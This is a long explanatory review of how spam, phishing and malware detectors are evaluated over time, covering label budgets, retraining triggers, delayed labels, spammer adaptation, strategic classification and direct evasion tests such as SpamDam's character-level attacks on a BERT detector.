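TREC's active mode allowed 1,000 labels, about one for every 75 messages. Sculley and Wachman used them on messages that their detector classified with low confidence. Its score is positive for spam and negative for ham, and scores further from zero mean greater confidence. The detector requested a label whenever the score was between −0.8 and 0.8. Once fewer than 50 requests remained, it narrowed the range to between −0.2 and 0.2.

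The table compares this method with other ways of supplying labels to the same detector, tftS2F.

| Messages with labels | Error |
| --- | --- |
| All 75,419 | 0.010% |
| Up to 1,000 with scores near zero | 0.014% |
| The first 10,000 | 0.023% |
| The first 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 at random | 2.95% |

Labelling only uncertain messages worked better than labelling the first 10,000, and it used a tenth as many labels. The other two versions of the detector did worse, at 0.041% and 0.048%, because they didn't use all their label requests. The right range of scores for requesting labels is hard to set in advance, since nobody knows how many uncertain messages will arrive.

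Random selection probably did so badly because its labels came in slowly. After 7,500 messages the detector would have had only about 100 labels, and the score counts every error from the beginning. The gap would probably be smaller in a test that scored only the last month.

Labeling only the messages the detector is uncertain about can miss new spam. If a campaign's messages score far below zero, the detector confidently passes them as ham and never selects them for labeling. An operator could reserve part of the labeling budget for randomly chosen messages or messages that users complain about.

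Malware researchers face higher labelling costs than spam researchers and have studied labelling budgets more closely. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combined labels for chosen samples with the detector's own guesses on Android and Windows malware. The best combinations performed about as well as full retraining and cut labelling costs by up to 90%. Spam filters would save less money this way, but users also have limited patience for labelling e-mail.

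### When to retrain

Retraining also takes computing time. Sculley and Wachman's detector retrained only after messages that it got wrong or classified with too little confidence, and each time it used only the most recent messages. Processing the whole public collection took 224 seconds with a window of 500 messages and 3,087 seconds with a window of 5,000. The longer window reduced the error only from 0.0099% to 0.0093% on that collection, but from 0.0166% to 0.0042% on the private mailbox. A tester with only the public collection would have concluded that the shorter window was almost as accurate.

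Another approach is to retrain only when something seems to have gone wrong, which is hard to notice without labels. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, looked for disagreement between detectors. They worked on spam blogs, which copy text from elsewhere on the web to carry advertisements or to raise other sites in search results. Their five detectors each used a different kind of feature, such as words, links or page formatting. For any two detectors:

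agreement = blogs that both label the same way ÷ all blogs checked

If a spammer changes the words but keeps the same links, the word detector starts making mistakes while the link detector doesn't, so they agree less often. Chinavle and colleagues trained on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and tested on 1,500 from 2006, checking agreement after every 100 blogs. They counted a pair of detectors as weak if its agreement fell below 95% of its original level. For retraining labels, they used either the five detectors' combined predictions, which need no human work, or the true labels.

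| Retraining rule | Retrainings | Accuracy, detectors' own labels | Accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| The detector in the most weak pairs | About 7 | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Both detectors in every weak pair | 15 to 18 | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| All five, every time | 65 | 95.1% | 96.4% |

Retraining about seven times achieved most of the gain from retraining 65 times when the detectors supplied their own labels, and a little over half of it with true labels. But the researchers shuffled the 2006 blogs, so the experiment didn't test gradual change. After the first retraining, the detectors had examples from the same period as the remaining test blogs, much as in a random split. The two years' blogs also came from different sources. And as Chinavle and colleagues acknowledge, detectors can agree and all be wrong, and the method then gives no warning.

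*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in 400 experiments on malware. Retraining only when a statistical test detected drift gave much higher accuracy than never retraining, and slightly lower accuracy than retraining on a fixed schedule. For phishing, Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, propose counting messages that look unusual for the class the detector assigned them, and retraining when the count gets too high.

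An operator may have new examples of only one class. Spam traps, for example, supply plenty of recent spam but no ham. Martins da Cruz and Cormack started with one month of old mail and added all newer spam, all newer ham, both or neither. Adding both gave the lowest overall error, followed by adding only spam. But adding only one class raised the error rate on the other, so a detector updated only with new spam blocked more ham. The Twitter repair by Chen and colleagues, which added mostly spam, seems to have had the same side effect.

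The benefit of updating was small in this experiment. Without updates, the area above the ROC curve rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over about ten months, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005% to 0.05% throughout. The updated detectors also had more training mail, which may explain some of their advantage.

### Errors in a campaign's first hours

After the 2006 track, Cormack concluded that the new collections were no harder than those of 2005 and that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters". The results support this for filters that receive regular corrections, but they don't show that a filter can recognise a new campaign before anyone has labelled a message from it.

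A hypothetical detector misses every message from a new campaign until it receives a label for one of them, then catches the rest. Two campaigns each send it one message an hour.

| Time | Message | Immediate labels | Labels 2.5 hours late | No labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Pills 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10:00 | Pills 2 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 11:00 | Pills 3 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
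| 12:00 | Pills 4 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 13:00 | Pills 5 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 14:00 | Loan 1 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 15:00 | Loan 2 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 16:00 | Loan 3 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 17:00 | Loan 4 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 18:00 | Loan 5 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| | **Recall** | **80%** | **40%** | **0%** |

The detector and the spam are the same in all three columns. With immediate labels and campaigns of 500 messages, recall would be 99.8%, even though the detector fails on every new campaign until it receives a label. A much better detector that catches 60% of messages from new campaigns without any labels would score 99.9%, so the two are hard to distinguish by their online test scores.

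How much a delay matters depends on how fast a campaign runs. If a campaign sends n messages at a rate of r per hour and labels take d hours, this detector misses about r × d + 1 messages, so:

recall = 1 − (r × d + 1) ÷ n

For a campaign of 1,000 messages sent over four hours, recall is 99.9% with immediate labels, 75% with labels an hour late and zero with labels four hours late. If the same messages go out over a month, an hour's delay barely lowers recall. A spammer could therefore beat this detector by sending faster, without disguising the messages any better.

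Methods with the same average score can also differ in how far their accuracy falls just after a change. In one of Wang and You's experiments, two methods both had an average accuracy of 0.639 during the blind adaptation zone, but the largest drop from the level before the change was 0.127 for one and 0.213 for the other.

Testers could measure this directly by scoring each campaign from the moment its first message reaches any mailbox in the test. They would fix the threshold in advance and report recall for the first hour, the next five hours and the rest of the campaign, along with the false positive rate. They should average over campaigns rather than messages, so that a few huge campaigns don't determine the result. They can use information from after the test to group messages into campaigns, because the groups affect only the scoring.

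The most informative figure would be recall on messages that arrive before the detector has a label for any message in their campaign. In the invented sequence, it is 0% in every column. This figure comes closer to measuring how well the detector handles new campaigns because it doesn't depend directly on how quickly users correct the detector. Testers should still report the labeling delay, since a longer delay means that more of each campaign's messages are counted.

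The 2007 TREC collection would suit this test because it contains, with few alterations, everything one server received over three months. Figures for small campaigns would be unreliable, and some campaigns may have run elsewhere before reaching that server. A low score would also not show why the detector failed.

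## From later data to adapting spammers: the argument and its premises

The step from a steady score on later mail to a detector that can withstand adapting spammers rests on four premises:

1. Spammers changed their messages to escape detection during the test period.
2. They were trying to escape detectors like this one.
3. The test data contain the messages that succeeded, with spam labels.
4. Spammers will adapt in future much as they have in the past.

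If all four premises hold, the detector has already withstood the kind of pressure it will face. It is then robust, meaning it will keep catching most spam after spammers start working against it. If any premise fails, the score can be just as steady but is much weaker evidence of robustness.

### Whether spammers adapted during the test

Fawcett described two causes of drift in spam. One is that topics come and go, as in two cases that had nothing to do with filters. The "Nigerian money" scam, in which a stranger asks for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank, made "nigeria" and "assistance" useful signs of spam, but the scam declined quickly after the arrest of the people behind it. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men, and the words specific to it soon lost most of their value as signs of spam.

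To see how common such episodes were, Fawcett took one site's spam from 2002, about 146 messages a week, and compared each word's weekly count with its average over the year. He marked a burst when a word appeared more than four times in a week and, by a chi-squared test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 1%. "Nigeria", "lagos", "assistance" and "beneficiary" all burst in week 18, the names of pornographic actresses in weeks 31 and 32, and "christmas" late in the year. Words such as "free" and "click" came back at intervals all year.

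Each word is tested in 52 weeks, so a 1% threshold could produce about one false burst for every two words, though the minimum count removes some of these. But chance is unlikely to explain four related words bursting in the same week. Recall could dip in a test period that includes week 18 even if no spammer tried to evade detection, and steady recall through that period would show only that the detector can handle a new topic.

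Fawcett's other cause is the arms race between spammers and filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple header filters caught. When filters began to scan the body, spammers disguised words by writing them as, for example, "mo|ney", or by inserting HTML comments that the reader never sees. They also padded messages with ordinary English words, often hidden from the reader, to mislead filters that assign weights to words.

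Several studies have looked for signs of this arms race over longer periods. In 2006 Pu and Webb ran one release of SpamAssassin over several years of spam and sorted spammers' techniques into those that died out (extinction) and those that survived although filters detected them (co-existence). Irwin and Friedman, in *SPAM CONSTRUCTION TRENDS*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from a five-year period and defined the categories formally. But a technique can die out for many reasons, so its history alone doesn't show that filters were the cause.

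Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, got closer by using six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, as a record of what filters could detect and when. With blocklists switched off, they ran every release on 2.2 million messages that Bruce Guenter's spam traps caught between 1998 and early 2010. For each release, they counted how many of its new rules matched an average message in each period. The count fell after the release date for every release except the last, which had been out for only eight months when the data ended.

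They took this as a sign that spammers notice when filters detect a technique and stop using it. But the count could also fall without any spammer noticing. Developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and a technique at its peak is likely to become less common anyway.

The most extreme case is the January 2007 release, which matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006 but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers quickly abandoned some peculiarities of their 2006 messages. Wang, Irani and Pu, who used the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, report that in 2006 one of Guenter's traps accepted mail through a wild-card address and filled up with spam, most of it duplicates. Guenter disabled the trap after that year, which may partly explain the sudden change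 in the archive.

The history of HTML tricks has a similar problem. Pu and Webb thought that filters had driven these tricks out. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against them first appeared in a release they date to June 2004, and thought this matched the decline. But the decline began at the end of 2003, so that release can't have started it. Other filters might have, since Fawcett mentions that some already removed bogus tags in 2003.

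The table gives the share of spam that used certain techniques before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against them.

| Technique | Year of the rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid date in the header | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Message ID with a telltale run of zeroes | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
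| Sending computer gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten techniques that died out and ten that persisted. Each technique that died out had been in at least 11% of spam beforehand, and each that persisted had been in 3% or less. This is partly arithmetic, because a technique found in 2% of spam can't fall by more than two percentage points. A fair test would compare techniques that became the target of a rule with equally common ones that didn't. If both groups declined at the same speed, the rules made no difference.

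Even when spam has clearly changed over time, adaptation to detectors may be only one of two plausible causes. Wang and colleagues found that spammers copied in extra recipients much less often between 2011 and 2013 than between 1999 and 2004. They suggest that filters had begun to count recipients, but also that people had learned to distrust messages with long recipient lists.

Changes in topic are also hard to track, because a change in spammers' audience can easily be mistaken for one. Wang and colleagues grouped the words of 5.1 million messages into ten topics and found that the leading topic changed much more often after 2004. One of the most frequent words for June 2008 is "dass", which they read as the name of a fighter aircraft's defence system. But "dass" is also German for "that", and the words around it include "angst", "kinder", "tabs doses" and "euro", so this looks more like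 German advertising for pills.

Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth, based on a 2004 analysis that reduced SpamAssassin's results on 2,500 messages to two dimensions. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues' summary, the dimension that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information, and the one that changed captured only 16%.

Spammers probably adapted to filters over periods of years, but it is much less certain that they adapted during any one test. Fawcett's topics came and went within weeks, while techniques such as HTML disguises faded over years. A test that covers ten days or three months may therefore include many new topics but very little adaptation.

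### Whether they were adapting to this detector

The main limit on the argument is that spammers don't target a detector nobody has deployed. Many detectors in research papers have only run on archived mail. The spammers who sent that mail were trying to get past the filters in use at the time, before these detectors existed.

The 1998 detector by Sahami and colleagues, for example, could treat night-time arrival as evidence of spam. If spammers still sent at night the next year, this feature would work just as well in a time-ordered test. But that would be because no important filter penalised night-time mail, so spammers had no reason to change their schedule. If a large mail provider adopted the feature, spammers could start sending at noon.

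Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies people who alter what they submit once they know how a classifier decides. In a simple version of its standard model, a spammer can replace a message x with an altered message x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and gains v if the message gets through. The spammer chooses x′ to maximise:

v × pass(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here pass(x′) is 1 if the detector passes the altered message and 0 if not. A spammer whose message would be blocked alters it if the cheapest version that passes costs less than v.

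Suppose a campaign is worth $500 to its sender if it gets through. The costs in the table are invented.

| What the detector relies on | Cheapest way past it | Cost | Does the sender evade? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour of arrival | Send at noon | $1 | Yes |
| Wording | Rewrite the message | $20 | Yes |
| Sending servers and linked domains | Rent new ones | $300 | Yes |
| The product itself | Sell something else | $2,000 | No |

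All four detectors could get the same steady score on later mail before deployment. That score depends on how much spam changed on its own, so it doesn't measure robustness, which depends on how much it would cost spammers to change their spam on purpose. Raising that cost can also help without stopping every spammer. For example, a spammer whose campaign is worth $200 would give up against the detector that relies on servers and domains.

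A related theory, performative prediction, studies models that change the data they are later used on. Let D(φ) be the mail that arrives when filter φ is in use, and let miss(θ, D(φ)) be the share of its spam that detector θ misses. If somebody tests a new detector θ on archived mail, the result is an estimate of:

miss(θ, D(φ)), where φ stands for the filters in use when the mail was sent

An operator who is about to install the new detector needs to know:

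miss(θ, D(θ))

These could be 5% and 30% for the same detector. Handling dates more carefully would not bring them closer, because the mail in D(θ) doesn't exist until somebody deploys θ.

Spammers can also adapt to a retrained detector. Once they have moved to sending at noon, a retrained detector stops treating night-time arrival as suspicious, so sending at night becomes safe again. In the theory, a model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. Even a stable detector may not be the best one, since another might lead spammers to send mail that is easier to catch.

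Fawcett made this point informally in 2003. He wrote that researchers mined data and deployed the results without considering that the environment "will react in turn". He suggested concealing the filter's methods, building deception into them, or deploying changes faster than spammers could respond. A secret filter may keep its score for longer, but the score would then depend as much on how well the secret was kept as on how hard the filter is to evade.

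How far the premise fails depends on the detector and how widely it is deployed. If the detector looks for the same things as the filters that spammers were trying to evade, the spammers' tricks may work against it too. For example, breaking up words with punctuation hurts any program that matches whole words, including one written ten years later. If someone installs a new detector on a single mailbox, spammers are unlikely to notice, so the test on archived mail may be a good guide to its future performance.

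But even detectors that do the same job can treat the same messages very differently. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing e-mails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to three mail providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. However, Yahoo also wrongly flagged between 58% and 66% of legitimate e-mails written by the same kind of model. Because filters can differ this much, spammers who adjust their messages until they pass one provider's filter may have almost no effect on how well another's works.

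The premise is most plausible when a widely deployed program is tested on mail sent after its release. SpamAssassin is the obvious example, because spammers used it to test their own messages. The fall in rule matches after each release is therefore more relevant to robustness than a steady score for a detector that was never deployed, although passing fashions in spam may explain part of the fall.

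### Whether the successful evasions are in the data

A test can count a spam message as missed only if the message is labelled as spam. Spam that a detector misses is often also missed by the people or software that label the data.

If labels come from a blocklist, a spam campaign that used new domains and was never noticed is labeled ham. User reports miss phishing that fools its readers. The problem is most direct when labels come from an older filter, because spam that got past that filter is labeled ham.

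The effect can hide nearly all of a decline. Suppose an archive receives 1,000 spam messages a year. The new detector and the older filter that supplied the labels both rely on wording, so the older filter also misses 90% of the spam that gets past the new detector. For simplicity, assume the older filter labels everything else correctly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam the new detector catches | 900 | 600 |
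| Spam it misses | 100 | 400 |
| Missed spam that has a spam label | 10 | 40 |
| True recall | 90% | 60% |
| Measured recall | 900 ÷ 910 = 99% | 600 ÷ 640 = 94% |

True recall falls by 30 percentage points but measured recall falls by only five, so a tester would report a slight decline and might well call the detector robust.

Spam traps avoid this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to write to them, so every message counts as spam whatever its wording. Calais Guerra and colleagues could therefore find spam that their filters missed. They grouped the messages in Guenter's archive by which of the six SpamAssassin releases detected them. One group, 12% of the total, got past nearly every release before the last, which caught all of it. No release caught more than a third of another group, which made up 11%. If a SpamAssassin release from 2005 had supplied the labels, most of both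 groups would have counted as ham.

The complete program may have caught some of these messages, however. Calais Guerra and colleagues switched off the blocklists, which normally contribute some of the points, but kept the usual threshold of 5 points. They expected this not to change the overall pattern. Most of the group that every release had trouble detecting also dates from before 2002, and they think earlier rules probably caught these messages and developers later dropped those rules.

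Spam traps also miss the most carefully targeted messages, because an attacker who studies a company and writes to its finance director will not write to a trap. Wang and colleagues add that the trap's domain can affect what it receives, because spammers often forge a sender at the same domain as the recipient.

The bias can also run the other way, making a new detector look worse than it would in use. If an archive contains only messages that an existing filter delivered to the inbox, all the spam in it has already evaded that filter. If people label it carefully, such an archive contains more successful evasions than ordinary mail does. Testers therefore need to know which filters the messages passed through before they were archived, as well as where the labels came from.

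### Whether future adaptation will resemble the past

Old spam tricks do come back. In 2003 Fawcett described spam that hid ordinary words from the reader to mislead filters. In July 2026 the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* reported that the security company Barracuda had found more than a million phishing e-mails that used much the same trick, hiding harmless text. The count covers only the messages that one company identified, and it doesn't measure what share of phishing used the trick or how often the trick worked.

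A 2020 study by Mohammad treats this kind of recurrence as normal. As Jáñez-Martino and colleagues summarise it, spam features may disappear and return every so often, so a filter that forgets old tactics becomes vulnerable to them again. Calais Guerra and colleagues also found old and new tactics side by side. The largest group of spam in their 2010 data, almost half the total, was of a kind that SpamAssassin had detected reliably since 2007. They suggest that some senders use outdated software or still believe their methods work. If some senders hardly adapt, a detector can keep a respectable average score while failing against those who do.

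Spam written by language models is the hard case for this premise because it could be a new form of evasion or the same spam written more cheaply.

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to measure how much unwanted e-mail AI writes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they trained programs to recognise machine-written text and ran them on unwanted messages from February 2022 to April 2025. In April 2025, models wrote 51% of the spam but only 14% of business e-mail compromise, in which an attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

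To calibrate their programs, the researchers assumed that people had written nearly all e-mail before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any earlier message labelled as machine-written as a false positive. This approach is sensible, but it relies on a frozen detector working equally well on later mail. If human spammers wrote differently in 2025, perhaps because they used grammar checkers or copied the new polished style, the false positive rate from 2022 would no longer apply and the 51% might be too high.

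The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but they expressed about as much urgency. Barracuda concludes that attackers mainly use the models to refine their e-mails rather than to change their tactics. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, agrees in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), and adds that the better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, especially for filters that count spelling mistakes as evidence, but neither account compares how often filters caught the two kinds of message. The Teesside test doesn't provide this comparison either, because it reports no human-written phishing sent from the same accounts.

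Even if language models only make writing cheaper, the premise can still be false. In the earlier example, a spammer would spend up to $500 to get a campaign through. Writing 1,000 versions by hand at $1 each would cost $1,000, which is too much, but a language model could write them at one cent each for $10. Rewording is one of the oldest spam tricks, but nobody would have used it on that scale at the old price, so earlier mail contains little evidence about how well detectors work against it.

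Barracuda found groups of messages that looked like reworded versions of one another, and suggests that attackers were testing which versions got past defences and attracted the most clicks. Rewording would hurt detectors that depend on near-identical copies, because a label for one message helps less with the rest of its campaign if every copy has different wording. It would affect detectors that rely on links or sending servers less, since rewriting the text changes neither.

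A tester could measure the effect by freezing a detector in October 2022 and scoring it separately on human-written and machine-written spam from 2025. The two sets should advertise the same kinds of product and come from similar servers, because senders who adopted language models early may also be better at avoiding filters in other ways.

### What a steady score is worth

Failures in these premises weaken the evidence from later data without making it worthless. Invented probabilities show by how much. Suppose that before any test a detector is as likely to be robust as fragile, where fragile means that spammers who worked against it would succeed. After a test result:

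probability of robust = P(result if robust) ÷ [P(result if robust) + P(result if fragile)]

This short form of Bayes' rule works because the two starting probabilities are equal.

| Result | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Probability that the detector is robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good score on a random split | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Steady score on later mail, under real pressure | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
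| Steady score on later mail, under little pressure | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% |

A good score on a random split is almost no evidence that a detector is robust, because fragile detectors nearly always score well too. If spammers were working against detectors like the one tested, a robust detector is twice as likely as a fragile one to keep its score on later data. If they weren't, fragile detectors usually keep their scores too, so a steady score is hardly better evidence of robustness than a good score on a random split.

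The 0.40 is well above zero because spammers may have tried the wrong tricks, or their successful messages may have gone into the archive as ham. Robust detectors fail to stay steady one time in five because topics, senders and ham also change.

Often the tester doesn't know how much pressure there was. If real pressure and little pressure seem equally likely, the chance that a fragile detector stays steady is the average of 0.40 and 0.75, or 0.575. The probability of robustness is then 0.80 ÷ 1.375, or 58%. Finding out whether spammers targeted the detector would be more useful than measuring its recall to another decimal place.

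A second steady year under real pressure would raise the 67% to 80% only if it were independent of the first, which it rarely would be. The same spammers may still be trying to evade the other filter, and a labelling method that missed their successes in one year will probably miss them in the next.

### What a large drop means

A large drop shows that the detector, without retraining, became worse at classifying this stream of mail. That may be all that matters to someone deciding how often to retrain it, but the drop is weaker evidence that spammers evaded the detector on purpose.

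The same invented numbers apply if every score that isn't steady counts as a drop. Under real pressure, a robust detector's score drops with probability 0.20 and a fragile one's with probability 0.60, so a drop lowers the probability of robustness from 50% to 25%. Under little pressure, the probabilities of a drop are 0.20 and 0.25, so a drop lowers the probability of robustness only to 44%. A detector's score may drop only because it met new topics, new campaigns or a different mix of senders, as probably happened on the worst of the ten days of Twitter spam.

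Comparing how much spam and ham changed can help show whether spammers were adapting. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ruano-Ordás and others that found concept drift in both classes and traced it to changes in business activity, marketing, language and the economy. Most people who write ham aren't trying to get past a filter, so its drift roughly shows how much mail changes for ordinary reasons. If ham changed as much as spam did, there is little need to suppose that spammers were adapting.

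Extra drift in spam is harder to interpret. Spam topics come in bursts, which topics in one person's correspondence usually don't, and the loss of a few large senders can change the totals, as it may have done on Twitter. Ham also complicates the comparison, because companies that send legitimate newsletters have good reason to avoid words that land them in the spam folder.

Looking at which features changed is therefore more informative. Suppose the word "money" appeared in 10% of spam last year and appears in 3% this year, while the figure for ham stayed at 0.5%. This could mean spammers have moved on to other offers. But if disguised spellings of the word rose from 0% to 7% of spam over the same period, spammers are writing about money as much as before and have changed only the spelling, which is good evidence of evasion.

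Testers can extend this check to the whole vocabulary by taking words that were equally common in last year's spam and comparing those the detector treats as strong evidence of spam with those it treats as neutral. If spammers are avoiding detection, the strong-evidence words should become rarer in spam while the neutral ones stay about as common. If old campaigns have merely ended, both kinds should become rarer. The words should come from many campaigns, because the strongest evidence is often a product name that disappears from spam once its seller is gone.

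This check still wouldn't show which detector spammers were avoiding, since any filter that weighs words would penalise "money". An operator who runs many domains could find out by installing the new detector on a random half. If spam to that half then changed more than spam to the rest, the new detector would be the likely cause. Spammers who send the same messages everywhere would shrink the difference, so the lack of one wouldn't prove that they had ignored the detector.

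## Later data compared with direct evasion tests

Testers can also measure how well a detector withstands evasion by deliberately altering spam that it catches and counting how much then gets through. In these direct evasion tests, the changes target the detector under study. Later mail can include such targeted changes only if someone has deployed that detector.

### What the attacker knows, may change and may spend

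The result of a direct test means little unless the tester states what the attacker knows about the detector, which parts of a message the attacker may change, and how much the attacker may spend. An attacker who knows every weight in a detector will get past it sooner than one who sees only whether a message arrived. Changing only the wording will never get a message past a detector that looks only at the sending server. Almost any detector fails against an attacker with no spending limit.

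An evasion test can limit the spammer's money, hours of work, trial messages or changes to each message. Researchers often limit the number or size of the changes because these are easy to measure. But a spammer may prefer ten changes that a program makes in a second to one change that spoils the sales pitch.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest between a spam detector and a spammer as a game. As in strategic classification, the spammer weighs cost against gain, but each change to a message has its own cost, so the spammer must find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through.

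The set of changes with the lowest total penalty for the sender isn't always the obvious one. The invented message "Claim your money today" had spam odds of 125 to 1, and a threshold of 0.9 blocks messages with odds above 9 to 1. Suppose the penalty is 6 units for disguising "money", because that makes the offer harder to read, 2 for disguising "claim", and 3 for adding "meeting".

| Changes | Odds of spam | Cost | Gets through? |
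| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 125 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Disguise "claim" | 25 to 1 | 2 | No |
| Add "meeting" | 12.5 to 1 | 3 | No |
| Disguise "claim" and add "meeting" | 2.5 to 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Disguise "money" | 6.25 to 1 | 6 | Yes |

The sender's best option is to leave "money" unchanged and make the other two changes, for a total of 5. If getting through is worth only 4, the sender changes nothing and the detector blocks the message. A real detector has too many features to compare every combination of changes, so Dalvi and colleagues devised a faster search that finds the combination with the lowest total, to whatever precision the tester chooses.

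They assumed that the spammer knows everything about the detector, including each probability it has learned, and expects the detector not to account for attacks. They worked out how a detector should classify mail from such a spammer. In their spam experiments, the adjusted detector could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. That result applies only to a spammer who behaves as they assumed, and the study mostly covers a single move by each side.

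Dalvi and colleagues also explained why learning methods for concept drift don't solve the problem. Those methods account for changes in the mail over time, but not for changes that depend on the detector.

Few spammers know a detector's exact probabilities. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a detector to evade it, a problem they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering. They worked on linear detectors, which add up a weight for each feature, and used spam for their experiments. Naive Bayes is linear in this sense, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Their cost function is also a simple sum:

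cost = the sum, over every feature i, of aᵢ × |xᵢ − bᵢ|

Here b is the message the spammer would ideally send, x is the altered version, and aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit.

A tester can also measure how much the attacker's knowledge matters by giving the attacker no inside information and counting the trial messages needed to get an acceptable one through. A spammer can run as many trials as he likes on his own copy of SpamAssassin, but to try messages against a large mail provider he needs accounts to send to, and the provider may notice.

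### Real spammers and chosen attacks

| | Later mail | Direct evasion test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who changes the spam | Spammers | A researcher or a program |
| Target of the changes | Filters in use at the time, if any | The detector under study |
| Cost of the changes | Real, but unknown to the tester | Set by the tester |
| Whether the spam still works | Probably, since people paid to send it | Only if the tester checks |
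| Successful evasions labelled as ham | Possible | Unlikely, because the tester knows which messages are spam |
| New topics and campaigns | Included | Usually absent |

A detector can do well on later mail and badly in a direct test, or the reverse. One that relies on the hour of arrival might do well on later mail but fail a direct test that changes when spam is sent. One that recognises known spam domains will still catch spam from those domains however it is reworded, but it will miss next month's spam if the senders have moved to new domains.

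A direct test can also mislead researchers about real spammers. Spammers may never use the researcher's attack because it costs too much or makes messages look odd to readers, or they may find a cheaper attack that the researcher never tried.

Detectors that do well on later spam might still tend to be harder to evade, but only experiments can show whether they are. For e-mail, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Bhuthegowda, 2018) includes both kinds of test. It trained detectors on single years of Bruce Guenter's spam and tested them on other years between 2000 and 2016, then tested a detector against attackers with fixed budgets. The yearly tests used Enron mail as the ham throughout, which breaks the constraint that ham and spam come from the same period. The attacks used synthetic data, so their results are hard to compare with those from the archive.

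### Text-message spam

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on text messages. They collected 76,577 distinct spam messages from screenshots posted on Twitter and on Weibo, a Chinese social network, between January 2018 and September 2023. They trained four versions of a multilingual BERT model, each on messages up to a different year, and measured recall on spam from later periods. The table shows recall for the first quarter of each year. A dash means that the training data already covered that quarter.

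| Training data up to | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 76% | 78% | 60% | 83% | 71% | 78% |
| 2015 | 73% | 68% | 52% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| 2018 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2021 | – | – | – | – | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues give both 99% and 95% as the share of spam the 2012 detector caught in held-out messages from its own collection. They attribute its lower recall on later messages to concept drift. But its recall was no lower in 2023 than in 2018, and the detector with training data up to 2015 did worse than the 2012 one in every quarter shown. If age were the main cause, the 2012 detector's recall should have been lower in 2023, and the newer detector should have done better.

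Language is probably a bigger cause. The collections from 2012 and 2015 are in English, while 96% of the Weibo spam is in Chinese and 35% of the Twitter spam is in English. More than 80% of the later spam was therefore in languages that did not appear in the two older detectors' labelled training messages.

The newer detectors' near-perfect recall is also hard to interpret, because the later data contain no ham. All the ham came from the two old English collections, so a detector could score close to 100% by learning that anything in Chinese is spam. Another detector, trained on a random 80% of all the messages, had this kind of weakness. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of the ham from the old collections, but 71% of the ham in a test that also counted ordinary tweets as ham. When Li and colleagues added tweets to the training data as ham, the false positive rate on that test fell to 0.7%, with recall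 at 96%.

For the direct test, the researchers attacked the detector trained on the random 80%. The attacker saw only the detector's output and could make up to five character changes to a message that readers would hardly notice. On 250 spam messages in 14 languages, the most effective kind of change got 6.8% past the detector with one change, 14% with up to three and 20% with up to five. The altered messages looked the same as the originals, so they would still be useful to a spammer.

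The same attack never succeeded on Chinese or Indonesian messages. The ham contains no collection in either language, so the detector may treat the language itself as a sign of spam, in which case changing a few characters won't help. That can't be the full explanation, because the ham contains no Spanish collection either, yet the attack worked on Spanish messages.

Li and colleagues attacked only a detector trained on messages from the whole period, so they had no later spam to test it on. They did not attack the four dated detectors, so their results can't show whether tests on later data agree with direct evasion tests. Running the same attacks on all four would be a start, ideally with ham from 2018 onwards.

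### Malware detectors attacked years after training

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) combines the two kinds of test by attacking Android malware detectors with altered apps from years after their training data. It covers seven types of detector and apps from 2008 to 2020. Of its two sets of features, one records 166 yes/no facts that an app declares, such as the permissions it requests, and the other counts 288 kinds of system call that the app makes while running.

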